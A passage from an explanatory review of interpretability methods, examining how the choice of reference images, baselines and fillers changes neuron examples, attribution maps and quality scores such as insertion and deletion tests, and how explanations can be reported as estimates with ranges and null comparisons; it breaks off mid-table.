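Merging datasets can hide a disagreement between them. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of the top ten activations in pairs of datasets and found that they overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, every top-ten sentence from one dataset had a higher activation than every sentence from the other, so the top ten after a merge would all come from the first dataset, and the pattern in the second would not appear. Ranking each dataset separately keeps both patterns visible.

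### Does this happen in image classifiers?

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for similar illusions in images. One could test this directly by collecting top-activating photographs from several sources and asking people to describe the pattern in each set without knowing which neuron it came from. The disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal labels suggests that such illusions may occur in images, but software chose those labels, and some of the disagreement came from differences in vocabulary.

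*Deephys* (2023), a tool for debugging networks when the data change, lets a person compare a neuron's top-activating images from a familiar dataset with those from a different one. In one familiar dataset of handwritten digits, each digit always appears in one particular colour, and some neurons' top images are all pink fives. These images can't show whether such a neuron responds to pink, to fives or only to the combination. Comparing them with the neuron's top images from a dataset in which the colours are shuffled among the digits, as *Deephys* does, can distinguish these possibilities.

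*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) argues the opposite, claiming that its method for describing neurons in words works well whatever images it uses. As evidence, it shows descriptions such as "colorful circular objects" based on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs. But sensible descriptions from a new dataset don't rule out the illusion, because neuron 221 also had a sensible description in each dataset, and those descriptions disagreed.

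### Choosing examples by relevance

A high activation shows that an image excites a unit, but not that the classifier uses this response. Achtibat and colleagues therefore rank images by the unit's relevance to a prediction. They build on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a class score and works backwards through the network. At each step, it divides the relevance $R_j$ of a unit $j$ among the units that feed into it:

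$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the layer below, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$. The more unit $i$ contributed to the sum, the more relevance it gets. Its total relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units above.

Suppose a unit in the next layer computes 2a − 3b and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Here a is the activation of the unit we are studying and b is the activation of another unit. In one photograph a is 10 and b is 8, so the result is −4 and the output is zero. In a second photograph a is 4 and b is 1, so the output is 5. If the next unit's relevance is also 5, our unit receives a relevance of 8 and the other receives −3. The second photograph ranks higher by relevance, but the first ranks higher by activation, even though our unit had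 no effect on the next unit's output there.

Rankings by activation and by relevance can differ considerably in real networks. For one unit in a ResNet, Achtibat and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.111 between average activation and average relevance across the unit's positions. At a single strongly active position, the correlation across images was 0.547.

Relevance also helped to explain a network's "safe" class, after an attribution map highlighted a watermark across a photograph of a safe. The top-activating images for the units involved suggested that they detected white strokes. Ranking images by relevance instead suggested that the classifier mainly used these units to detect white strokes in writing. One of the units also helped the classifier to recognise whistles, mops and can openers, whose photographs often had similar watermarks. For other classes, it had a legitimate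 use, detecting a puma's whiskers or a spider's web.

Relevance can be computed for one class at a time, so an analyst can see these uses separately. But the images still come from a reference dataset. If it contained pumas and spider's webs but no watermarks, ranking by relevance would show only the legitimate uses. Synthesising images avoids this limit. However, *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) cites an experiment in which synthetic images were less informative than natural ones.

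A user study gives some support for the overall approach. Participants used explanations to judge whether a black border around a photograph had affected the classifier's prediction. With relevance maps for individual units and matching example images, they correctly recognised an effect 89 per cent of the time and correctly ruled one out 73 per cent of the time. With Integrated Gradients, the figures were 54 and 50 per cent, about the same as guessing. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of ranking by relevance, because the competing methods showed no example images. The result for Integrated Gradients may also depend on its baseline, since the method can't attribute anything to a black border when the baseline is black.

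### What an average describes

Example images leave out everything below the top of the ranking. An average includes every image in the reference dataset but can hide the differences between them. Suppose a classifier of animals relies on the background when an animal is in water but mostly on the animal's shape when it is on land. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background's importance is 0.8 for each water photograph and 0.1 for each land photograph. If a share $p$ of the photographs show water, the average is

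$$0.8p + 0.1(1 - p) = 0.1 + 0.7p$$

| Share of water photographs | Average importance of the background | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.21 |

An analyst would conclude from the first collection that the classifier relies heavily on backgrounds, and from the last that it hardly uses them. The importance for any single photograph is either 0.8 or 0.1, so neither average describes any of them. An auditor who rejected classifiers with an average above 0.5 would reject this one whenever more than 57 per cent of the photographs showed water.

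Each average correctly describes its own collection. If a wildlife camera takes 90 per cent of its photographs over water, 0.73 is the right average for that camera, but it is a mistake to treat it as a fixed property of the classifier.

### When an average supports a false hypothesis

The same problem affects experiments that change part of a network and measure the result. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal forum note, describes how researchers usually change a component, compare the average of some measure before and after, and conclude that the component matters if the average moves as predicted. But the average would still move in that direction if they added examples on which the change has no effect.

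Suppose switching off a unit lowers the class score by 2 in 70 photographs and raises it by 1 in the other 30. The average score falls by (140 − 30) / 100 = 1.1. This supports the hypothesis that the unit raises the score, although the unit lowers it in 30 of the 100 photographs.

The note's author had seen this problem twice, both times in language models. In one case, the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. A feature inside the model seemed important on average, but it was active only when the names appeared in one of the two possible orders.

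Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations to make a behaviour more likely. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested them on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. They computed each vector by averaging the difference in activations between answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not. The effect varied widely from question to question. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour for almost half the questions.

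Tan and colleagues found that the effect often depended on irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was "Yes" or "No", even though they had balanced these details when computing the vectors. A balanced dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that an average applies to each part of it. Similarly, a collection with equal numbers of water and land photographs gives an average of 0.45, which is wrong for both.

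The note recommends reporting the variance alongside the average. For the animal classifier, a standard deviation of 0.21 around an average of 0.17 would show that the photographs differ a lot. But the collections with 90 and 10 per cent water photographs have the same standard deviation, so that figure can't show which photographs differ or why. The note also suggests measuring how much of the variance a suspected factor explains, but warns that researchers who try many factors may find one that fits by chance. One commenter replied that the weakness was already familiar from Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and other methods that summarise a model's behaviour on a chosen dataset.

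### What subgroups solve

Reporting water and land photographs separately solves the problem in the animal example. Both analysts would report 0.8 for water and 0.1 for land, whatever the mix in their collections. They could also use these two numbers to calculate the average for any other mix, such as the photographs from a particular camera.

This works only if the photographs within each group are similar. Suppose the land photographs consist of forest scenes, where the background's importance is 0.02, and snow scenes, where it is 0.5. The average for land is 0.1 if one in six shows snow, and 0.26 if half do. The analyst could split the land photographs again, but each split leaves fewer photographs per group. A collection of 50 photographs with 10 per cent on land has only five to divide between forest and snow.

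An analyst who doesn't know which groups of images matter can derive them from the classifier. Lam, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks*, group images using the boundaries between classes in the last part of a network. Starting from one photograph, their software looks for a region that contains as many reference images as possible, but as few as possible that the classifier puts in a different class from the photograph. It then gives one explanation for the whole region, on the grounds that the same boundaries decide the class of every image in it.

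Lam and colleagues' method doesn't need labels, but it still needs reference images. It measures how representative an explanation is by counting the reference images in its region, so the same region could score 900 with one collection and 100 with another. The software also samples the boundaries from the reference images. If a region of dogs is large enough to include some cats, but the collection lacks those cats, nothing will show that the region is too large.

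No way of dividing a collection can reveal a subgroup that isn't in it. If every photograph shows an animal in water, the analyst can report that the background's importance is 0.8 for water but can say nothing about land. If the classifier is later used on a population in which 30 per cent of the animals are on land, water contributes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the overall average and land could add between 0 and 0.3, so the average could be between 0.56 and 0.86. Calculating even this range requires knowing the share of animals on land, which the analyst can't learn from the collection.

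## Can quality scores show which reference images are right?

The usual scores for explanation quality need reference images too, which makes it hard to use them to choose between reference sets. An analyst with several sets and no strong reason to prefer one could explain the classifier with each, score the explanations, and keep the set that scores best, but would still have to choose reference images for the scoring.

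### The insertion and deletion tests

The deletion test checks whether the pixels at the top of an attribution map matter to the classifier. The software replaces the highest-ranked pixel with some other value and records the class score. It then replaces the second pixel as well, then the third, until nothing of the photograph is left. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, write the result as a sum:

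$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixels and $x^{(i)}$ is the photograph with its $i$ highest-ranked pixels replaced. If the map ranks the pixels well, the class score drops sharply early on, so a lower sum is better. The insertion test starts with every pixel replaced, restores the highest-ranked ones first and adds up the scores, so a higher sum is better.

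Like SHAP, both tests need something to put in the gaps. This filler is a second reference, separate from the one behind the map.

The bird photograph illustrates how the filler affects the scores. Its score is 3 × wing + 2 × sky, which is 4.2 for a wing value of 0.8 and a sky value of 0.9. If the filler comes from a forest photograph with a wing value of 0.3 and a sky value of 0.1, replacing the wing first lowers the score to 2.7 and then to 1.1, which add up to 3.8. Replacing the sky first lowers it to 2.6 and then to 1.1, which add up to 3.7.

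| Filler | Deletion score, wing first | Deletion score, sky first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both features | 1.8 | 2.4 | Wing first |
| Sky photograph | 5.4 | 6.9 | Wing first |
| Forest photograph | 3.8 | 3.7 | Sky first |

The attribution map computed with forest photographs as the reference ranks the sky first, while the one computed with sky photographs ranks the wing first. Each map scores higher than the other when the quality test uses the same reference images as that map.

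The same thing happens in every linear model. Replacing pixel $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight, and an early replacement lowers more terms of the sum than a late one. The best order therefore replaces pixels from the largest $w_i(x_i - r_i)$ to the smallest. This is the pixel's Integrated Gradients attribution with $r$ as the baseline, so no map can score better than the Integrated Gradients map whose baseline equals the filler.

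The size of the attributions also has no effect on the test scores. As the share of sky photographs in the background set fell from 100 to 25 per cent, the sky's attribution rose from 0 to 1.2, but the wing still ranked first. All of those background sets therefore get the same score, whichever filler the test uses.

### Rankings that follow the filler

In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in trained networks. They used zero as the baseline for Integrated Gradients and SHAP but filled the gaps in the tests with random values, and both methods did worse than expected. When the researchers repeated the tests with fixed fillers from 0 to 1, both methods did much better with fillers near zero and much worse with fillers of 0.75 or 1. Scores varied less for expected gradients, which average over many baselines.

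Replacing a pixel that already equals the filler changes nothing, so, as Hsieh and colleagues point out, that pixel can't improve either score, however important it is. With a black filler, for example, a map's scores don't improve when it correctly highlights a black dog.

A method can also do well on one test and badly on the other. On 100 ImageNet photographs with random filler, SHAP's insertion score was 28, slightly below the 32 for a random ordering of the pixels. Its deletion score was the best of all the methods, at 143 against 315 for the random ordering. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP picked out pixels that are easy to disrupt but not meaningful.

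Picard and colleagues prove that the choice of filler can decide which method scores best, even for a linear model. When the filler is zero, the best methods are those that rank pixels by weight times value, including Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Their other filler adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it. The average change in the model's output then depends only on the weight, and they conclude that simple gradients score best.

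The printed proof of this second result has a sign error. Adding the noise increases a pixel's value by 0.5 on average, so starting with the largest weights would raise the class score, which is the worst outcome in a deletion test. The result holds if the software subtracts the noise. With either sign, the best order depends only on the weights, so it will usually differ from the best order for zeros.

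In their main experiment, Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They used 11 fillers, including solid colours, noise and shuffled pixels. They call the deletion test unreliable for comparing methods because its rankings changed so much from one filler to another, and they warn that someone could choose a filler to favour a particular method.

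The insertion rankings were much steadier, but that steadiness came from a flaw in the test, which starts from an image made entirely of filler. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the network's training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from more natural images. Picard and colleagues argue that the insertion test mainly rewards maps that bring the network back to familiar images in a few steps.

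### Did the classifier lose information or see something strange?

A class score can fall after a replacement because the classifier has lost something it used, or because the altered image looks strange. Picard and colleagues credit Jain and colleagues (2022) with naming this problem "missingness bias". They add that the problem is slightly easier to handle in vision transformers, which process an image as a list of patches, because a patch is a natural unit to remove.

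When Picard and colleagues filled gaps in the usual way on a vision transformer, the deletion rankings were as unstable as they had been on the ResNet50, and the insertion rankings were less stable.

Filler that looks empty to a person may still lead a network to predict a class. For most of the fillers tested, the ResNet50 confidently assigned classes to images made only of filler. An insertion test that starts from such an image therefore starts with evidence for some class.

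Picard and colleagues looked for a filler that removes information without producing strange images. They measured removal by how far the class scores shrank, and strangeness by the distance between the filled image's internal activations and those of the nearest training image. Among the standard fillers, those that removed more information also produced stranger images.

Software that fills the gaps with plausible content produces more natural images but can put the evidence back. If a classifier relies on snow, the software may replace the snow with more snow, so the classifier's score stays high and the test penalises a correct map. Using the winter landscapes as SHAP's background set hid the same dependence. In another of the paper's examples, one map ranked scattered pixels highest and another a more structured area. The software produced nearly the same picture from both, so both got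 the same deletion score.

Picard and colleagues therefore propose generating a filler for each network by optimising an image until all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are close to zero, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of real photographs. This filler gave a better balance between removing information and avoiding strange images, although the optimisation may not find the best image.

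A better balance doesn't prove that the resulting rankings are right. The generated filler also looks very different from one network to the next, so comparing explanations of two networks would mean using a different test for each.

### Three baselines and three winners

DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, report an insertion score of 0.256 and a deletion score of 0.097 for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet18, which gives a DiffID of 0.159. They expect the subtraction to cancel distortions caused by altering the images.

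Subtraction doesn't cancel the effect of the filler. In the bird example, with zeros as the filler, the difference is 4.8 when the wing is removed or restored first and 3.6 when the sky is. With the forest filler, it is 3.0 for the wing and 3.2 for the sky, so the higher score still switches from the wing to the sky. Picard and colleagues tested the same difference, under the name Symmetric Relevance Gain, with 12 attribution methods and 10 fillers. The rankings were as unstable as those from the separate tests.

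Kim and colleagues also measured how DiffID changes with the baseline used to compute the map. They explained 500 ImageNet photographs with three methods. Two of these, Guided and Spectral Integrated Gradients, replace the straight path from the baseline to the photograph with another path. The black baseline is an image of zeros.

| Method | Black | Mean | Blurred copy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
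| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

The best-scoring baseline depended on the method, even though all three methods explained the same ResNet18. Integrated Gradients scored almost twice as well with a blurred copy as with black, while Guided Integrated Gradients scored best with the mean and the spectral version scored best with black. The score therefore can't show which baseline is right for the network. At most, it shows which baseline suits a given method in this test, and part of any advantage may come from a similarity between the baseline and the filler.

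The ranking of the methods also changed with the reference image. Spectral Integrated Gradients ranked first with the black and blurred references, but Guided Integrated Gradients ranked first with the mean reference. With the blurred reference, standard Integrated Gradients overtook the guided version.

Kim and colleagues interpret the narrow range of scores for Spectral Integrated Gradients as robustness to the choice of baseline. The score was steadier, but the maps may still have changed, as the bird's did while its test scores stayed the same. Testing whether the maps are stable would require comparing the attributions themselves.

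### Scoring an explanation against its own reference

One way to avoid a mismatch is to test each explanation with the reference that produced it. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) do this in *OperatorSHAP* for networks that predict physical fields, such as the flow of air around a cylinder. They restore a random set of regions, leave the rest at the baseline, and compare the change in the network's output with the sum of the restored regions' attributions. They repeat this for 10,000 sets and report $R^2$, which equals 1 if the sums match the changes every time.

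This is a sensible check on whether a list of attributions summarises the network's behaviour relative to one baseline, but it can't be used to choose between baselines. For the additive bird score, the attributions predict every change exactly, so every background set gets a perfect score of 1, including the one that assigns the sky zero attribution. Similar scores across baselines therefore don't mean that the explanations agree.

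When features interact, a quality score can favour the less informative reference. Both references in the wing × sky example had a wing value of 0. The one with a sky value of 0.9 gave the wing 0.72 and the sky 0, and these attributions exactly predict how the classifier's score changes when features are restored. The one with a sky value of 0.1 gave the wing 0.40 and the sky 0.32, but restoring only the wing raises the classifier's score by 0.08 instead of the predicted 0.40, and restoring only the sky doesn't raise it at all. The first reference fits better because it leaves out the sky's role, which makes the explanation simple, so an analyst who chose by fit would miss that role.

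Stiller and colleagues used a baseline of zeros for most of their experiments because it is the easiest to interpret and lets them compare cases. They acknowledge that it sometimes creates physically implausible inputs that disrupt the network's prediction. Explanations based on such inputs could still have a high $R^2$, which measures only how well the attributions fit the network's outputs for those inputs.

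### Tests that change the question

Some tests avoid the filler or make it less harmful. Hsieh and colleagues search for the smallest change to a photograph that makes the classifier choose another class. If a map has found the important pixels, a small change to them should be enough to switch the class, while a change to only the other pixels should need to be large. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for modern networks, so they estimate it with software designed to fool classifiers.

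Hsieh and colleagues' test needs no filler, but it measures sensitivity close to the photograph, which gradients also measure. Simple gradients did worse than Integrated Gradients in the ImageNet insertion test (86 to 110), but slightly better when Hsieh and colleagues changed only the lower-ranked pixels (27.1 to 26.0, higher is better).

Another test, ROAR, deals with strange images by retraining. It replaces the top-ranked pixels in the dataset's images with mean values, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. The new network learns that the filler carries no information. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to about 30 per cent when Spectral Integrated Gradients chose half the pixels for removal, lower than for any other method they tested. However, this result shows what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels,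 and the original classifier may have relied on only some of the evidence available to it.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the highest-ranked pixels fall on the object that people have labelled. This test needs neither a filler nor retraining, but it would give a correct map of the snow-detecting classifier a low score, because the snow lies outside the labelled object. Tests that use outlines of diseased areas in medical images have the same problem.

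### What a score can settle

Scores are most convincing when a difference is large and holds across different tests. In Hsieh and colleagues' experiment, Integrated Gradients beat a random ordering in both ImageNet tests, even though its baseline did not match the filler. It scored 110 against 32 for insertion, where higher is better, and 257 against 315 for deletion, where lower is better. Its maps therefore contained some information about what the classifier used. A method that can't beat a random ordering under several fillers probably has a serious fault.

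Rankings are less trustworthy when scores are close. Kim and colleagues compared ten methods on the ResNet18 using both DiffID and ROAD, a test that fills gaps in a way designed to keep their shape from revealing the class. In both tests, Spectral Integrated Gradients came first, Blur Integrated Gradients second and Input×Gradient last. But SAMP, a method that searches for a good path, fell from third to eighth, while standard Integrated Gradients rose from eighth to fourth.

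Comparing scores can also be useful when the filler suits the analyst's question. The pathologist comparing a tumour slide with healthy ones could fill the gaps with healthy tissue and score every map that way. A map computed against other tumour slides might then score badly just because it was made for a different question.

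## How should reference images be chosen, sampled and reported?

Quality scores can't determine which reference images to use, so analysts have to choose them on other grounds. They can match the reference set to the training data or to a particular question, which changes the images it contains. Larger or better-drawn samples reduce the variation between draws. Ranges, confidence intervals and checklists let readers see that an explanation depends on its reference images, but they don't reduce that dependence.

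### Matching the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise analysts to choose a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training images. They also conclude that a concept-based explanation applies only to images like those in its probe dataset. An explanation based on a matched dataset would therefore at least apply to the kind of image the designers intended the classifier to handle.

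They admit that this is "easier said than done". Few large datasets have concept labels, so researchers mostly use Broden or CUB, a collection of bird photographs. A hospital that wanted a matched probe dataset for its X-ray classifier would probably have to label one itself. Matching is much easier for methods that need no labels, such as SHAP, because the analyst can draw the background set from the training images.

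The evidence for the advice is indirect. Neither ADE20k nor Pascal is the classifier's training data, so comparing them can't show that a matched dataset gives a more accurate explanation.

Matching can also hide a shortcut. Suppose every training photograph for the bird classifier has a sky value of 0.9. A matched background set then consists of sky photographs, so the sky gets zero attribution although the classifier uses it. If someone uses the classifier in a forest, a bird with a wing value of 0.8 scores 2.4 + 0.2 = 2.6, which is lower than the 2.7 for a photograph of open sky with a wing value of 0.3. A user could not predict this error from the matched explanation.

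This is an extreme case, because classifiers usually learn a shortcut from a difference between classes. In the photographs of wolves and huskies, only the wolves had snow behind them. A reference set drawn from all the training photographs would include scenes with and without snow, so snow would receive an attribution. An analyst who used only wolf photographs as the reference would hide the effect of the snow. A reference set in which most photographs share a feature also reduces that feature's attribution. If 90 per cent of the reference photographs show sky, the attribution of sky is 0.16, compared with 1.5 for the wing, and a reader might dismiss it.

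A matched reference is a sensible choice for explaining how a photograph differs from the others the designers collected. To find out whether the classifier will work in other settings, an analyst needs reference images of scenes missing from the training data.

### Choosing a reference for a stated question

The pathologist's comparison of tumour slides with healthy ones follows from a question, not from the mix in the training data. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* builds this comparison into both the reference and the formula. For each tumour slide, the software draws an equal number of patches from each of 30 tumour-free slides and pools them to form the baseline. It then blends the features of the baseline with those of the slide in 50 steps. Ordinary Integrated Gradients would track one class score along this path, but the new method tracks how far all the class scores have moved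 from the baseline's:

$$\mathrm{CIG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\,\bigl\lVert f(z_\alpha) - f(x')\bigr\rVert^2\, d\alpha$$

Here $f$ returns the list of class scores, and $z_\alpha$ is the blend of the baseline $x'$ and the slide $x$. The double bars with the exponent mean that the software squares the difference in each class score and adds up the squares. The attributions sum to the squared distance between the slide's scores and the baseline's.

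For the additive bird classifier, which has only one score, this formula multiplies each Integrated Gradients attribution by the total gap in score between the image and the reference. Against a forest photograph the gap is 3.1, so the wing gets 1.5 × 3.1 = 4.65 and the sky gets 1.6 × 3.1 = 4.96. Against a sky photograph the gap is 1.5, so the wing gets 2.25 and the sky still gets zero. The new formula therefore depends on the reference as much as the old one does. It also loses some information about direction, because the attributions sum to a positive number whether the image scores higher or lower than its baseline.

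To test the method, the researchers started with patches from slides of the opposite class and replaced them with the target slide's own patches, highest-ranked first. They scored how soon the classifier predicted the correct label, with earlier predictions scoring higher. The table shows average scores for CLAM, a widely used slide classifier.

| Type of slide | Random order | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | Contrastive Integrated Gradients |
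|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes | 0.356 | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.950 |
| Kidney, clear cell | 0.276 | 0.730 | 0.729 | 0.776 |
| Kidney, papillary | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.093 | 0.204 |
| Kidney, chromophobe | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.209 |
| Lung, adenocarcinoma | 0.147 | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.312 |
| Lung, squamous cell | 0.200 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.603 |

The contrastive formula scored highest in every row, but both versions of Integrated Gradients used the same opposite-class baseline, so we can infer little from this about the choice of reference. The plain gradient, which needs no baseline, did as well as ordinary Integrated Gradients, so there is no sign that healthy patches helped by themselves. A run with zeros or the dataset's average as the baseline would have tested this directly.

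The test may also favour these maps, since the test's filler comes from the same class as the maps' baseline. With a simpler classifier, the scores for the lymph node slides were almost equal (0.962 for Integrated Gradients and 0.965 for the contrastive version). On lung adenocarcinoma, another path method outperformed the contrastive one (0.302 versus 0.281).

The better argument for this reference is that it fits the pathologist's question. But for the kidney and lung slides, the opposite class is another type of cancer, so the maps show what distinguishes one cancer from another. A doctor who wanted to know how the cancer differs from healthy tissue would need a different reference.

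After naming the reference class, an analyst must still choose which of its slides to use. Suppose the healthy slides come from one hospital and the tumour slide from another that uses a darker stain. If the classifier responds to the stain, the map will attribute some of the classifier's output to it. An analyst looking for shortcuts might want this comparison, but one interested only in tissue differences should take both kinds of slide from the same hospital.

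### Several references and a range

An analyst with more than one reasonable reference can use them all and report each result. For the five background sets in the bird example, a useful report would give the sky's range, 0 to 1.6, and name the sets that produced the lowest and highest values. The mean of 0.8 alone would not show how much the results vary between sets.

The mean attribution is especially unhelpful to an auditor who wants to know whether the classifier uses the sky at all, because each additional set of sky photographs would pull it closer to zero. The largest attribution, positive or negative, is better evidence.

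A range covers only the references the analyst tried, so it isn't a confidence interval. For example, three collections of sky photographs from three countries would all give the sky an attribution of zero, but their agreement would provide no information about how the classifier treats forests.

With SHAP, the analyst can vary the mix of background images without collecting more, by calculating the attributions against each image once and then weighting sky and forest photographs differently in the average. This requires enough images of each kind to begin with. In the bird example, the wing ranks above the sky whenever sky photographs make up more than 6.25 per cent of the set. Reporting this threshold shows readers how much the ranking depends on the mix.

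Differences between maps can also have other causes. Sarpong and Commey suggest a short series of checks for two attribution methods that disagree. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same class score and divide the image into the same features, then checks the rules for filling in missing features and the baselines. Finally, the analyst compares each result with a longer, more accurate run to measure its approximation error. Someone comparing two reference datasets can use the same checks to make sure that only the reference has changed.

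It may be better to leave some references out of the range. Sarpong and Commey call a baseline of zeros "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image, but Spectral Integrated Gradients got its best test score with a black baseline, so this rule isn't settled. A better reason to exclude a reference is that the network gives erratic outputs for it or for its blends with the photograph.

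### Larger and better samples

Once the analyst has chosen a population, the remaining problem is sampling noise, which shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, cite a relative error of 10 per cent with 100 random points and 1 per cent with 10,000. Larger samples take a lot of computation because the classifier has to process extra images for every reference.

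Baniecki and colleagues propose choosing a small sample that represents the full set better than a random draw would. They call the approach "compress then explain". The software looks for a subset whose averages are close to those of the full set for many different properties at once. It measures closeness with the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \sup_{h}\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{X \sim P}[h(X)] - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q}[h(X)]\,\Bigr|$$

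$P$ is the full set and $Q$ is the subset. Each function $h$ assigns a number to every image, and the formula finds the function whose averages over $P$ and $Q$ differ most. Functions that vary too sharply between similar images are excluded. Because SHAP also averages over the reference set, a subset with a small discrepancy should give attributions close to those from the full set.

For a collection that is half sky and half forest, the ideal subset of ten images has five of each and gives the sky an attribution of exactly 0.8. A random draw of ten has five of each only about a quarter of the time, and each forest photograph beyond five adds 0.16 to the attribution.

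Baniecki and colleagues compared explanations based on random and compressed samples with explanations based on a much larger validation set. On five tabular datasets, compression reduced the average error by 20 to 45 per cent and made repeated results about half as variable. For expected gradients on image classifiers, it reduced the error by 35 per cent for handwritten digits (MNIST), 40 per cent for pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and 21 per cent for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Random sampling needed two to three times as many images to reach the same accuracy.

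Compressing ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to 128 took only about 5 to 10 seconds, with each image represented by 512 activations from a ResNet18. But the ImageNet experiment measured only how well the subset matched the full set. The gains in explanation accuracy for images were measured on much smaller pictures.

The benefits also vary with the model and the measure. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* tested the method on the Give Me Some Credit data with 100 background rows. For the FT-Transformer, compression increased the share of runs in which a customer's usual leading feature ranked first from 70.2 to 80.3 per cent, but another feature still ranked first in about a fifth of runs. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from those for the full training set in 16 per cent of comparisons with compression and 6 per cent with random sampling. Baniecki and colleagues had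 measured the average size of the errors, and a small average error can still reverse the order of two features with nearly equal importance.

Compression preserves any bias in the full set. If three quarters of the collection's images show sky, so do three quarters of the images in a perfectly compressed sample, and the sky gets 0.4 every time. Rare groups can also disappear from the sample. A group that makes up 0.1 per cent of ImageNet's validation set has 50 images, but its proportional share of a 128-image sample is about an eighth of one image. An analyst who cares about such a group should sample it separately and weight the results.

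### Explanations as estimates with a null comparison

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

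Méloux and colleagues got a similar result with the language model BERT. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment with some success.

They therefore recommend running the same method on a network with the same architecture but random weights. A finding counts only if the trained network's result is clearly stronger than the random network's. For classifiers trained on a network's activations, the test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The test would also be useful for concept activation vectors. For example, the average AUC of 92 per cent for the ADE20k vectors would be easier to interpret next to the figure for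 an untrained ResNet18.

Méloux and colleagues call this test a very low bar, and it can't reveal a poor choice of reference images. If every reference image has the same sky as the image being explained, the sky gets zero attribution in both the trained and the random network, so an auditor might conclude that the trained classifier has learned nothing about the sky.

This follows from their broader argument that the system to be explained consists of the network and a distribution of inputs, so changing the inputs changes the system. They also ask whether a question is identifiable, meaning that the available data single out one answer. Suppose one classifier computes 3 × wing + 2 × sky and another computes 3 × wing + 1.8. If the sky value is 0.9 in every photograph, both give the same scores. An analyst who sees only these scores can't tell which classifier uses the sky, however many photographs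 there are. Adding a few forest photographs with lower sky values would show which one does.

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report a confidence set, a range of explanations compatible with the data, instead of a single explanation. For 100 references sampled from the half-sky collection, a typical 95 per cent confidence interval for the sky's attribution runs from 0.64 to 0.96. For a collection that is one-quarter sky photographs, it runs from about 1.06 to 1.34. Larger samples would narrow both intervals, but around different values.

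With only sky photographs as references, the sky's interval has no width because every sample gives the same zero. Reporting this as a precise estimate of the weight the classifier gives to the sky would be misleading, because the data can't show that weight.

### What a reader needs to know about the reference

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting feature attributions. Three items define the question by specifying the model and the score being explained, the features and how the software draws the map, and the reference. Four describe how the method fills in missing features, which path or sampling scheme it follows, which mathematical properties it satisfies, and how large its approximation error is, with random seeds and variances where relevant. The last three cover the evidence: a randomisation test, measures of accuracy and stability, and the method's known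 weaknesses in that setting. They do not present the list as an agreed standard.

Their example for an image classifier takes only a few lines. It explains the class score of a ResNet50 using Integrated Gradients with 200 steps. The baseline is the photograph blurred by a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 30 pixels. The integration error is below 1 per cent, based on a comparison with 2,000 steps. But the example gives an insertion score of 0.74 without naming the filler, so a reader can't interpret the score.

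Sarpong and Commey consider baseline dependence a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or claim that their attribution is the only correct one. This is a reasonable standard for honest reporting, but naming the source of the reference may not be enough. In their credit example, they mention 1,000 samples from the training data but not how many of those customers repaid, so a reader can't tell whether the comparison is mostly with customers who repaid or with those who defaulted.

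A fuller description of a reference dataset would include the following details, shown here for the bird classifier.

| Detail | Example | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
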